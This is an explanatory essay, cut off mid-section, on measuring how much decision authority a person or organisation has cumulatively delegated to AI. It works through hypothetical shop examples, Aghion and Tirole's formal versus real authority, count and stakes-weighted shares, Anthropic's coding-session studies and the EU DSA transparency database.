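# Measuring how much decision authority a principal has cumulatively delegated to AI

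## What does handing decision authority to AI mean, and what must a measure of it capture?

Delegating decision authority to AI means letting an AI system make decisions that a person or an organisation would otherwise make. Examples include a chatbot that grants refunds and an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks through software with little supervision) that chooses which experiments a laboratory runs. People mostly delegate one task or one permission at a time, and no single step shows how much they have delegated in total. Economists studied the same difficulty among human employees well before modern AI, and still do. More recently, policy researchers and AI companies have begun to publish relevant figures.

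In January, the owner of a hypothetical small shop lets an AI answer customers' emails and grant refunds of up to $50. In April she lets it reorder stock, up to $2,000 an order. In July she lets it set prices within 15% of the list price. In October she has it read job applications and shortlist five candidates, from whom she hires. How much decision authority has she handed over by December?

The shop owner could say she has handed four jobs to AI. She could say she has handed over nearly everything, since emails and price changes make up most of the choices in an ordinary week. Or she could say she has handed over very little, because she still decides on the lease, the bank loan and what kind of shop it is, and can switch the AI off at any time. All three answers are reasonable, but they use different scales.

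The shop owner is the *principal*, the person or organisation that the AI acts for and whose authority it uses. *Decision authority* is the power to settle which of several options goes ahead. Her rules on refunds, orders and prices are *standing permissions*, which let the AI take a class of actions without asking each time. Her *cumulative delegation* is all the decision authority she has handed to AI by a given date and not taken back.

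The shortlist is a less clear case because the AI only recommends candidates. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) treats authority as specific to the action, so permission to propose, recommend, execute, approve or stop does not include permission to do any of the others. By this account, the owner has formally kept the authority to hire, though she may not have kept it in practice.

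### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) gave this problem its standard vocabulary. *Formal authority* is the recognised right to decide, and *real authority* is effective control over what gets decided, whoever holds the right. In their opening example, a large company's shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

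Their model shows how the two come apart. A principal and a subordinate face several projects that look identical until somebody investigates. The principal learns what each project is worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate learns it with probability *e*. An informed principal picks her own favourite. An uninformed principal knows that some projects are bad enough to make a blind pick worse than doing nothing, and that the subordinate's favourite is on average worth something to her, so she does best to accept his proposal. Three outcomes are possible:

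- the principal's own choice goes ahead, with probability *E*;
- the subordinate's choice goes ahead, with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*;
- nothing happens, with probability (1 − *E*) × (1 − *e*).

In October, the shop's owner reads enough applications to form her own view on 70% of vacancies, and the AI finds a suitable candidate 90% of the time. The AI's choice therefore prevails in 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% of cases. During the Christmas rush, she forms her own view on only 10% of vacancies, so the AI's choice prevails in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases. The AI's real authority has tripled, even though she still signs every contract and has granted no new permission.

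In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal rubber-stamps her adviser's proposals because it is sensible to do so when she knows less than he does, not out of laziness. They list overload and urgency among the causes. Some parts of the model fit AI badly, since the subordinate exerts effort because he expects a private benefit from the project he likes, but the part about information applies readily to AI.

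Suppose the AI picks the candidate the owner would have chosen herself in 80% of cases. Aghion and Tirole would still say the AI has real authority over 81% of hires, but it changes the result in only about 16% of all hires (0.81 × 0.2). A reader who cares only about outcomes may prefer the smaller number, and much of the later disagreement about measures is over which of these two quantities to measure.

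*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole to AI and argues that a system can gain real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even while managers keep formal sign-off. The shop owner chooses freely among five applicants, but she never meets the other sixty. By the standard in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, her approval risks becoming ceremonial unless she can inspect the evidence, ask for further checks and overrule the recommendation in practice.

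She can still switch the AI off, so she has given nothing away permanently. Aghion and Tirole call this arrangement *contingent delegation*, in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the principal can step in afterwards at a cost. If cancelling a stock order costs the shop $80, she will let every mistake worth less than $80 stand, so the AI decides within that margin.

### Stock, flow and capability

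Cumulative delegation is a *stock*, a quantity measured at a point in time, such as the authority the AI now holds. Most published figures are *flows*, which measure a quantity over a period, such as the number of decisions the AI made this month.

The number of decisions an AI makes and the authority it holds can change independently. Suppose the AI makes 3,000 decisions for the shop in December and 900 in January, when trade is slow. The flow of decisions has fallen by 70%, but the AI's permissions are the same. In February the owner raises its limit on stock orders from $2,000 to $10,000. If no order that month exceeds $2,000, a count of decisions will not reflect the change, even though she has delegated a good deal more authority.

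Anthropic's *Economic Index* of September 2025 is a typical measure of flow. It found that "directive" conversations, in which users delegate complete tasks to Anthropic's Claude models, had risen from 27% to 39% of its sample, and interpreted this as users entrusting Claude with more autonomy. That may be right, but a share of conversations in a period doesn't measure how much decision authority any one user has left with the AI. The same limit applies to Anthropic's June 2026 work, in which a classifier listed the meaningful decisions in a coding session and attributed each to Claude or to the user.

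The stock of authority the owner has explicitly delegated is easy to define as every permission she has granted to date and not withdrawn, with overlaps counted once. Permission to run clearance sales, for example, is mostly contained in permission to set prices. Turning this list of permissions into a number requires a way to weigh refund decisions against hiring decisions. The list also omits authority that moved without any grant, as in the hiring example.

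Authority is also distinct from capability. A model that could negotiate the shop's lease has no authority over the lease until the owner gives it some. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) notes that a model may be certain about a decision it has no right to make. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), which deals with supply chains, also distinguishes authority, meaning which decisions an agent may make, from autonomy, meaning how independently it makes them in practice. Access can let an AI do more than it has authority to do. An AI with the password to a supplier's account, for example, may be able to cancel contracts that the owner never meant it to touch. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore asks assessors to look at what a system can cause as well as what it is permitted to do.

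Still, a software update that makes the AI more capable can increase its real authority even if nobody changes a setting. In the model above, a better AI means a higher *e*. If the owner still forms her own view of 70% of vacancies while an upgrade raises *e* from 0.6 to 0.9, the AI's share of hires rises from 18% to 27%. Aghion and Tirole also find that a principal checks less when her subordinate is more likely to be informed, which would raise the share further.

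### Why anyone would want the total

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the most developed case for concern in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI seizing power. In their account, institutions stay roughly in line with what people want because firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. That need shrinks as AI replaces people. Competition also rewards whoever delegates more, because a firm that insists on human checks moves more slowly than its rivals. Even if each handover makes sense on its own and every AI system follows its instructions faithfully, the handovers can add up to this loss of influence.

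Kulveit and colleagues think people would not necessarily notice that they are delegating too many decisions to AI and stop, because the pressures spill over from one system to the next. For example, companies that profit from automation can spend the profits on shaping policy and opinion in favour of more of it. Measurement bears most directly on whether people notice, since they can hardly see how much they have delegated in total if nobody adds it up. Kulveit and colleagues also call for metrics such as the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the scale of unsupervised AI spending.

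The argument links plausible mechanisms but includes no measurements of how far the process has gone. It also concerns whole societies, whereas a single shop owner who hands over her pricing remains in charge of her shop in most ways that matter to her, and may gain better-stocked shelves and free evenings. A rise in total delegated authority therefore doesn't prove harm. Kulveit and colleagues list how to distinguish helpful augmentation from displacement of human influence among their open research questions.

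*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a study from the policy research organisation RAND, reports that "no widely accepted metrics exist" for tracking the erosion of human decisionmaking. It notes that existing evaluations of AI cover capabilities, safety and alignment but not the effect on who decides. Moon and Boudreaux's own proposal uses coalitions, the groups able to settle an outcome. In a RAND interview, *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes thousands or millions of reasonable delegations adding up to a situation in which no human is really deciding anything. He cares most about the trend. Tracking a trend for one principal needs only a measure that stays the same from year to year.

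### Four tests for a measure

A measure needs a defined unit and a denominator. A count such as "the AI made 3,000 decisions in December" has neither. If the AI reprices 300 items in a shop overnight, the owner could log one decision or 300. The count also doesn't show the AI's share of the shop's decisions, which would be about 94% if the total were 3,200 but 10% if it were 30,000.

A measure of delegated authority must track authority, not just use. Stanford University's SALT Lab studied Claude conversations from April and May 2026 and found, according to Anthropic's (2026) summary, that over half involved people delegating consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Yet in nearly three-quarters of conversations, the person set the direction while Claude assisted. Claude classified the conversations, and Anthropic concedes that a badly worded question can put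 them in the wrong category, so the exact shares should be treated with some caution. Still, the findings show clearly enough that people can bring serious work to an AI without letting it decide.

The gap between the work and the decisions handed to AI is wider at AI companies themselves. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes between handing over work, review and decision-making. Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged as of November 2026. But according to the report's public sources, humans at the leading companies still set the higher-level directions and make the consequential go/no-go decisions.

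A measure should also allow comparison over time and between principals. Volume measures compare poorly over time because they hit a ceiling. For example, a share of AI-written code that already exceeds 90% has little room to grow. Ratios of AI work to human work have no ceiling, but they grow so large that they mean very little. Pistillo and colleagues cite a mathematical project in which OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours and generated 130 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce). They roughly estimate that one person reading full-time would need 3,500 to 4,500 years to read that much.

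Delegation is hard to compare between principals because each company reports by its own metrics. A deeper problem is that written permissions may misdescribe who made decisions before the AI arrived. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) describes a hypothetical company that sets up an AI agent to approve discounts according to its official list of roles, while its staff actually rely on someone with no formal authority in the system. Two companies with identical written permissions could therefore have handed over quite different decision authority.

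Finally, a measure should be hard to game. The shop owner could have the AI present its 300 price changes as one batch, click "approve", and report that the AI decided nothing. More subtly, counting how often she overrules the AI can miss disagreements that never surface. Aghion and Tirole noticed that in human organisations, a subordinate who knows his preferred project will be rejected keeps it to himself. The count therefore needs correcting for self-censorship.

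Pistillo and colleagues doubt that any single measure can reliably capture how far a company has gone. The candidates fall into five families:

- Counting measures divide the decisions the AI made by all the decisions in the same domain and period.
- Weighted measures multiply each decision by what depends on it, or by how hard it is to undo, before dividing.
- Permission measures describe the range of actions the AI may take, whether or not it has ever taken them.
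- Override measures record how often the principal rejects, changes or stops what the AI decided or recommended.
- Influence measures estimate how far the AI settled a decision that a human signed.

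## How many of the decisions does the AI make?

Counting measures come down to one fraction, the *count share*. If the AI made *A* decisions and the principal and her staff made *H*, it is

*A* / (*A* + *H*).

The hard part is settling what one decision is.

### One decision or forty

Every Monday the shop's AI reorders stock. It goes through a list of 200 products, finds 40 that are running low, chooses a quantity for each and sends the supplier a single order. The owner makes ten decisions of her own that week.

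| What counts as one decision | AI | Owner | Count share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole order | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| Each product ordered | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Each choice of product and each choice of quantity | 80 | 10 | 89% |
| Each product considered, ordered or not | 200 | 10 | 95% |

The AI did the same work in every row, so an owner who wanted to look in charge could report the first row, and a software salesman could report the last.

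Counting decisions more finely changes the AI's share only if the AI's decisions and the human's split into different numbers of pieces. If each AI decision splits into *a* pieces and each human decision into *h*, the ratio of AI decisions to human ones changes from *A*/*H* to (*a*/*h*) × (*A*/*H*), so equal splits cancel out. In the table, *a* rises from 1 to 200 while *h* stays at 1, because nobody split the owner's decisions into smaller ones. One of her ten decisions may have been next month's staff rota, which covers 60 shifts and could be counted as 60 decisions.

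Philosophers met this problem when they tried to measure freedom. Hillel Steiner proposed a ratio of the same form as the count share: the number of actions that nobody prevents a person from doing, divided by that number plus the number that somebody does prevent. But the same movement can be described in any number of ways. For example, a driver who puts an arm out of the window also signals a turn. If each description counts as a separate action, the numerator and the denominator both become arbitrary. Ian Carter argued in *The Measurement of Pure Negative Freedom* (1992) that a closer account of how to tell one act from another answers the objection that freedom can't be measured, and he developed that account at length in *A measure of freedom* (1999).

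Carter identifies each action by where and when it happens. A driver who moves an arm once performs one act, however many ways it can be described. To keep the count finite, Carter divides space and time into a grid with a smallest unit. He gives an act more weight the further its foreseeable consequences extend over space and time, counting overlapping consequences only once.

On this account the Monday order is one act, since the AI sends one message. If the supplier's software accepted only one product per message, the same order would be forty acts. Carter's weights mostly remove this difference, because the same goods arrive on the same shelves either way. But the weights measure physical extent, so a lorryload of bottled water could outweigh the choice of a new shop manager. Carter can accept this because he wants to measure freedom as such, which he thinks has value beyond the value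 of particular options, and he therefore rejects weighting options by how good they are. That reason doesn't apply to the shop owner, who wants to know about these particular decisions.

She can still use the first half of his method and count an event only once, even if it has several names. For the rest, she may do better to follow the welfare economists who rank sets of options by how much freedom they offer. They leave the meaning of "option" open and choose whatever level of detail suits the question. This gives her a workable count, but a neighbour who chose a different level of detail can't compare his count with hers.

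A study of eating shows how much a count of decisions can depend on the wording of the question. In 2007 Brian Wansink and Jeffery Sobal asked 154 people how many decisions they made each day about eating and drinking. The average answer was 14.4. They then asked the same people how many decisions they made about when, what, how much, where and with whom to eat at a typical meal, multiplied the answers by the number of meals, snacks and drinks in a day, and got 226.7. Wansink and Sobal interpreted the difference of 212.3 as "mindless" decisions, which people make without noticing. The estimate of more than 200 decisions a day spread widely, and *The "Smart Dining Table"*, a paper on tracking how people eat, repeats it as 200–250.

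Claassen, Mata and Hertwig (2025), in *The (mis-)measurement of food decisions*, reject that reading. Their institute's summary, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The myth of 200 daily food decisions*, attributes the gap to the *subadditivity effect*: people give higher totals when somebody asks about the parts of a thing separately than when somebody asks about the whole. If that is right, the 212 missing decisions came from the questionnaire. (Wansink later lost his academic post and journals retracted 18 of his articles, but this study isn't one of them, and the criticism concerns its method.)

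The two averages differ by a factor of almost 16. Suppose an AI and a person each make half the decisions when both sides are itemised, but the AI's decisions are counted from an itemised software log and the person's from her answer to one general question. If her answer falls short by the same factor, the AI's count share comes out at 94% instead of 50%. Any comparison of machine logs with human memory risks this error, which always raises the AI's share.

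Claassen and colleagues argue that theories of decision-making give little guidance on what a single decision is. They don't offer a better number, but ask researchers to define decisions, such as choosing salad over pasta or skipping a serving, within a concrete situation. For the shop, a decision could be how much of one product to order on one Monday, counted only if the owner would have stopped to think about it when she did the ordering herself.

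### Planning and execution in coding sessions

The closest thing to a measured count share comes from software development. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. A language model read the transcripts and attributed decisions to Claude or the user. It also sorted the decisions into planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) and execution (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run), so each session had one share for planning and another for execution.

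Users made about 70% of the planning decisions on average, and about 20% of the execution decisions. Claude made the remaining 30% and 80%.

These two figures don't determine what share of all decisions Claude made, because that also depends on how many decisions of each kind there were. In a session with ten of each, Claude would make 3 + 8 = 11 out of 20, or 55%. With ten planning decisions and 90 execution decisions, it would make 3 + 72 = 75 out of 100. With 990 execution decisions, the share would approach 80%. A longer program with more files to edit would therefore raise Claude's overall share even if the user made the same proportion of the planning decisions.

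Pooling can also reverse a trend. Suppose that a year later Claude makes half the planning decisions and 85% of the execution decisions, both larger shares than before. Users now bring it more open-ended problems, so a typical session has 60 planning decisions and 40 execution decisions. Claude makes 30 + 34 = 64 of the 100. The pooled share has fallen from 75% to 64%, while the share of planning decisions that users kept, which most of them would care about more, has dropped from 70% to 50%.

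The boundary between planning and execution decisions is debatable too. Anthropic counts the choice of programming language as execution, although a company may live with that choice for a decade. If Claude chose the language and the user made every planning decision, the session would look like one in which the user had kept control.

The AI's share also depends on whether it is averaged over sessions or calculated from all decisions together. Suppose Claude makes one of the four decisions in a short session and 90 of the 96 in a long one. The average of the two session shares is 59%, but Claude made 91% of all the decisions. A principal adding up what she has delegated needs the second figure, because the session average gives short and long sessions equal weight. Anthropic's 70% and 20% are session averages.

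Anthropic checked some of the model's classifications against automatic records. Over 90% of the sessions the model labelled as creating or changing code did show code changes, which is reassuring about its labels for the kind of work but doesn't test its attributions of who decided what. Anthropic also says that its classifiers agree with a stronger reference model on most sessions, and that the sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be a reliable check.

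This method probably also underestimates the user's share of decisions, because the transcript contains a great deal of Claude's reasoning and very little of the user's. Each prompt sets off about ten actions by Claude on average, along with some 2,400 words of output. A user who reads a piece of code, considers changing it and leaves it alone has arguably made a decision, but the transcript doesn't record it. The stock order example had the same problem of uneven splitting. The bias probably lowers the user's share of execution decisions more than her share of planning decisions, since users tend to type out what they want built. The gap between the two shares is 50 percentage points, so some difference would very likely remain after a correction, but I wouldn't put much weight on the exact 20%.

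The same data also give a reason not to use the amount of AI activity as a substitute for counting decisions. Activity does rise somewhat with the AI's control. Claude took about eight actions per turn when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. But activity also rises with the user's expertise, from about five actions per prompt for novices to about 12 for experts. Experts get more work out of each instruction because they know what to ask for, which is not evidence that they have handed over the decisions.

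The study covers only interactive sessions, in which a person and Claude take turns. It leaves out sessions in which nobody is typing, which Anthropic says make up a substantial part of total use. Claude presumably makes a larger share of the decisions in those sessions.

### Counting tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published four months earlier, uses *tool calls* as its unit, which requires no judgement about what a decision is. A tool call is one action that an AI agent takes through software, such as editing a file or sending a message. The researchers sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, the interface through which other businesses build Claude into their products.

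Anthropic had little alternative to studying individual tool calls, because it can't see how its customers have built their agents and has no reliable way to tell which requests belong to the same piece of work. A single tool call is visible however the agent is built, so researchers can define it identically across thousands of customers, but they see each action in isolation. To study whole sessions, they used Claude Code, where Anthropic can link the requests and see, for instance, how often users interrupt. However, Claude Code is one product with mostly one kind of user.

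Sampling by tool call over-represents long workflows. Suppose customers run 900 refund jobs that need four calls each and 100 coding jobs that need 200 calls each. The refund jobs make 3,600 calls and the coding jobs make 20,000, so a random sample of calls will be about 85% coding even though coding is only 10% of the jobs. The usual remedy is to divide each call's weight by the number of calls in its job, but Anthropic can't do this because it can't link calls to jobs.

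The effect on the published results could be large. Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of the sampled calls. If coding jobs averaged ten times as many calls as other jobs (a made-up ratio), coding would be only about 9% of jobs. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample reflects the volume of agent activity and not necessarily the distribution of uses.

The number of tool calls is also a poor measure of the number of decisions. An agent may open 30 files before it makes any choice a person would recognise as a decision, and then delete 500 customer records with one command. If it decides to refuse a refund, it may make no tool call.

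More basically, the sample contains only what the AI did, so it provides a numerator but no denominator for a count share. The closest figure is that 73% of calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. In Anthropic's manual checks, Claude, which classified the calls, was nearly always right when it found no human involved but sometimes found one who wasn't there, so the true figure may be lower. On the other hand, a customer's staff may review the results later, where Anthropic can't see them, so the AI didn't necessarily decide the other 27% alone. Even an accurate 73% would show only that a person was involved in some way, not that the person made the decision.

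Elapsed time is another measure that doesn't require defining a decision. In Claude Code, the median turn lasted around 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile (the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. But a faster model makes the same choices in less time. Anthropic sells a mode of one model that produces output 2.5 times as fast, and using it would shorten every turn without giving the user any more of the decisions.

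### A count required by law

The European Union has made one kind of count compulsory through its Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to give users a *statement of reasons* whenever they remove or restrict content. As *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025) explains, this duty comes from Article 17(1), and Article 24(5) requires platforms to submit the statements to a public database, which the European Commission has run since September 2023. Each statement records whether the platform made the decision by fully automated means, partly automated means or neither. The platform is the principal, the unit counted is one restriction, and the database includes both machine and human decisions.

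In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3,804,771,378 statements from 367 active platforms over the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Platforms had marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

A few companies dominate the industry-wide count behind the 43% share. According to an independent tabulation, *EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly · 2023*, Google Shopping alone can file hundreds of millions of product removals in a month. By comparison, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, counted 630 million statements from the eight largest social media platforms in the second half of 2025. If a large shopping site changed how it labels delisted products, the 43% could jump without any change in how anyone moderates speech.

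The figures vary widely by platform. In Trujillo and colleagues' data, TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated, while Facebook and Instagram marked none. Pinterest described 99% of its decisions as partly automated. X marked practically all of its decisions as involving no automation but also recorded making them on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible.

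Platforms must also publish periodic transparency reports with totals for the same activity, which can be used as a check. In them, Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation, and Pinterest reported very high levels of solely automated moderation. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) had already described this mismatch for X, Facebook and Instagram.

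By a rough calculation, the share of decisions counted as fully automated could range from 24% to 89% depending only on how platforms label them. TikTok's fully automated decisions alone make up 24% of the 630 million statements. If Facebook and Instagram had labeled all of their decisions fully automated, the share would be at least 62%, and adding the decisions that Pinterest called partly automated would bring it to 89%. The true figure must be lower than 89%, because it is extreme to assume that all of these decisions were fully automated.

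Many decisions are missing from the database as well. Trujillo and colleagues compared the number of actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own rules, which should be about equal in the two sources:

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
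| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| YouTube (excluding advertisements) | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| X | none | 20.87 million |

Two counts can agree on the total number of decisions but disagree on the share that were automated. YouTube's two totals for advertisements are within 2% of each other, but the automated shares differ by between 46 and 68 percentage points (calculated from a statistical distance, Cohen's *h*, of 1.5).

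The European Commission had tried to prevent such mismatches by introducing a common template for the reports from July 2025. It says the categories in the two sources now match, so that anyone can check one against the other. Trujillo and colleagues did so for the first six months under the new template and found substantial inconsistencies at all eight platforms. They think part of the cause is that platforms interpret "solely", "partially" and "not" automated differently, and they ask for clearer definitions. Outsiders can't settle the question from the statements themselves, because the database excludes personal data and doesn't link statements to the content concerned. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) grades the statement format against ten questions about what a decision record should preserve, and gives it "none" on whether a reader could re-derive the decision.

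The legal unit also leaves out decisions to keep content up. Suppose a filter scans 100 million posts and removes one million, while human moderators examine 100,000 posts and remove 50,000. The filter accounts for 95% of the platform's 1.05 million statements, but it makes 99.9% of the decisions when decisions to keep posts up are included. The database also records automation of any kind, so a simple list of banned words counts the same as an advanced AI model.

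I think the 43% tells us very little about how much platforms have delegated. The database is more useful for following one platform over time, provided the platform keeps its labels and coverage constant. It also shows that a legal duty to count decisions doesn't by itself produce a reliable count share, even with a fixed form and billions of entries.

### New decisions and transferred ones

Even with a perfect count, the AI's share can rise without the principal giving up any decisions, because the total grows when the AI makes decisions that nobody made before. Suppose a second-hand bookseller and his AI each make 500 decisions in the first year, so the AI's count share is 50%. In the second year he starts selling online and has the AI adjust the price of each book as demand changes, which nobody in the shop had ever done. The AI makes 49,500 decisions that year and the bookseller makes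 the same 500 as before, so the AI's count share rises to 49,500 / 50,000 = 99%.

In the third year he hands the AI 200 of his own decisions, including which collections to buy. He loses real control, but the AI's share of the decision count rises only from 99% to 99.4%.

The count share here combines decisions that moved from the principal to the AI with decisions that exist only because the AI makes them easy. To separate them, he can list the decisions he made in a base year and later check what fraction of them the AI now makes. This *transferred share* is 0% in the second year and 200 / 500 = 40% in the third. Statisticians measure inflation similarly, by pricing the same basket of goods every year.

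The published measurements don't separate decisions that people used to make themselves from decisions they never made, and doing so could change how one interprets the results. Anthropic gives the example of a lawyer who uses Claude Code to build a script that finds missing clauses in a folder of contracts. Claude presumably decides how to write nearly all of the code, but the lawyer didn't write code before, so she didn't hand those decisions over. If the script replaces her reading of the contracts, she has handed over the judgement about which clauses are missing, and a classifier that lists the coding decisions in the session may not list that judgement. A professional programmer, by contrast, would have handed over most of the same coding decisions.

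Content moderation may have the same problem on a larger scale. Trujillo and colleagues note that Pinterest filed about two statements for each monthly user in the second half of 2025, up from about 0.5 in the first data it submitted to the database. They find the increase odd and don't explain it. Automation might have made it easy to restrict content that nobody would have examined before, or Pinterest might have changed what it reports.

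The transferred share has its own weakness, which is that new decisions can reduce the effect of old ones. The bookseller still sets a list price for every book, so list prices still count as his decisions. But if the AI may move each price by up to 40% several times a day, his list price no longer determines what customers pay. For each decision on his list, he needs to check both who makes it and whether it still has the effect it had in the base year.

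The list also goes out of date. After five years, half of the bookseller's original decisions may concern suppliers and shelves that no longer exist. He will then have to draw up a new list, and the new figures won't be directly comparable with the old ones. A business that used AI agents from its first day has no list from before it used AI. Its owner can only compare her business with a similar one run by people, and guess which of the AI's decisions she would otherwise have made herself.

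## How can decisions be weighted by what is at stake?

A count share treats the choice of printer paper and the choice of a new warehouse as one decision each. The *stakes-weighted share* gives each decision a weight, *w*, according to how much depends on it, and then takes the AI's part of the total:

(sum of *w* over the AI's decisions) / (sum of *w* over all decisions).

Suppose a small manufacturer's AI makes 990 routine purchases of $50 each in a year, while the director signs ten supply contracts of $20,000 each. The AI makes 99% of the decisions, but weighting each decision by its dollar value reduces the AI's share to about 20% ($49,500 of $249,500).

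Weighting by money also eases the problem of what counts as one decision. An order for 40 products costs the same whether the buyer logs it as one decision or 40, so splitting it doesn't change the AI's share. But somebody has to choose the weights, and that choice can affect the result as much as the choice of unit did.

### What goes into a weight

The amount of money a decision moves is easy to look up, but it can be a poor measure of what is at stake. Suppose the ten contracts renew deals with suppliers who all charge about the same, so a bad choice would cost only $500 per contract, while a bad $50 purchase wastes $25. If each decision is weighted by the cost of a bad choice, the AI's 990 purchases total $24,750 and the contracts total $5,000, so the AI's share is 83%.

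A measure of authority should weight decisions by the cost of a mistake alone, or multiply that cost by an error rate that is the same for whoever decides. Using each decision-maker's own error rate would give less weight to the decisions of whoever is more accurate. Say the AI and the director each make 100 decisions in which a mistake costs $1,000, and the AI errs 1% of the time and the director 5%. The expected losses are $1,000 and $5,000, so the AI's share of the total is 17%, although it made half of a set of identical decisions.

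Weights also depend on whether they reflect what people expected or what happened. Suppose the shop's AI refuses a $30 refund, and the customer's angry post costs the shop $10,000 in sales. Judged by its outcome, this was one of the AI's biggest decisions of the year, but beforehand it looked like thousands of others. If the AI spends the whole summer budget on electric fans and the shop breaks even, a weight based on the outcome would be near zero, even though the AI could have ruined the business. Authority concerns what could have happened, so weights set beforehand measure it better. But they rely on forecasts, and an owner who wants a low figure can forecast low. Outcomes are still useful for checking the forecasts, for example if losses forecast at $100 keep turning out to be $1,000.

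The weights also depend on whose stakes are included. When the AI leaves an applicant off the shortlist, the shop loses very little, because other good people have applied, but the applicant may lose a year's income. Sixty rejections add little to the total if the weights cover only the owner's stakes, but they could outweigh all the stock orders if the weights cover the applicants' stakes too. An owner who wants to know how far she still runs her own business can reasonably use only her own stakes, while a regulator would want to include the applicants'.

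Finally, a few very large decisions can dominate the sum. If the manufacturer's director also buys a $1 million building, the AI's share by money falls from 20% to 4%, although nobody has withdrawn any authority from the AI.

| Weight | AI's purchases | Director's decisions | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per decision | 990 | 10 | 99% |
| Cost of a bad choice | $24,750 | $5,000 | 83% |
| Money spent | $49,500 | $200,000 | 20% |
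| Money spent, in the year of the building | $49,500 | $1,200,000 | 4% |

If the director had handed over all ten contracts in the year she bought the building, the AI's share would still have been 20%, as in the year before, so it would not have shown the large handover.

Shrinking the large weights doesn't solve this. If each decision is weighted by the logarithm of its dollar amount, the AI's share in the year of the building purchase is about 97%, which is close to its share of the number of decisions. Reporting the share separately for each size of decision is more informative. The AI made all the decisions under $100 and none of those over $10,000, and buying a building doesn't change either fact.

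### Counting options instead

Dollar amounts are less useful for comparing unlike decisions, such as hiring an assistant and changing a price. Counting the AI's options doesn't solve this problem, because the number of options doesn't reflect what is at stake. The shop's AI may move the price of a bar of soap by up to 15% either way, so in steps of one per cent it has 31 prices to choose from. An AI that may hire any of five applicants has only five options. The count would therefore assign more authority to pricing the soap than to hiring, even though more is usually at stake in hiring.

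Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that a few harmless-looking assumptions lead to exactly this result. They were among the welfare economists who rank sets of options by freedom, and their ranking ignores how good the options are. They proposed three axioms:

- **Indifference between no-choice situations.** Any set with only one option offers the same freedom as any other set with only one option.
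- **Strict monotonicity.** A set of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- **Independence.** Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change how they rank against each other.

All three axioms sound reasonable for an AI. If the owner tells the AI to charge exactly $10, it has nothing to decide, and the same is true if she tells it to hire a particular applicant. Yet only one consistent ranking satisfies all three, and it ranks sets by "simply counting the number of available options", a principle that Pattanaik and Xu call naive.

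A short derivation with four options, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, shows why. The sets {*a*} and {*c*} rank equally because each has one option. Adding *b* to both keeps them equal, so {*a*, *b*} ranks equally with {*b*, *c*}. Likewise, {*b*} ranks equally with {*d*}, and adding *c* to both makes {*b*, *c*} rank equally with {*c*, *d*}. So {*a*, *b*} ranks equally with {*c*, *d*}, whatever the options are. Repeating these steps shows that all sets of the same size rank equally. Since {*a*, *b*} ranks above {*a*}, adding *c* to both puts {*a*, *b*, *c*} above {*a*, *c*}, so a larger set always ranks higher.

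Giving options different weights means giving up indifference between no-choice situations, the principle that all single options rank equally, as Klemisch-Ahlert (1993) explains in *Freedom of choice*. If each option has a positive weight and sets are ranked by their total weight, the ranking satisfies strict monotonicity and independence, but it treats all single options as equal only if all the weights are equal. Klemisch-Ahlert thinks there is good reason to reject this equal treatment. One option might guarantee a person enough to eat and the basic liberties, while another means starvation and severe restrictions, and she doesn't think being confined to the first is equivalent to being confined to the second.

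The axiom is even easier to reject if the items in a set are whole decisions, because permission to make one hiring decision doesn't have to count the same as permission to make one pricing decision. But any positive weights satisfy the remaining two axioms, so these axioms no longer determine a single ranking, and the owner has to base her weights on something else.

Pattanaik and Xu acknowledge that independence ignores how similar the options are. If the AI may set prices in steps of a tenth of a per cent, it has 301 options instead of 31, but hardly any more authority. For options on a numerical scale, Klemisch-Ahlert develops a ranking in which a new option adds freedom only if it falls outside the range of the existing ones. Both sets of prices run from 15% below the list price to 15% above, so they would rank equally. This solves the problem of finer steps, but it doesn't help compare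 decisions about job applicants with decisions about soap prices, because the two don't share a scale.

### Decisions without a common unit

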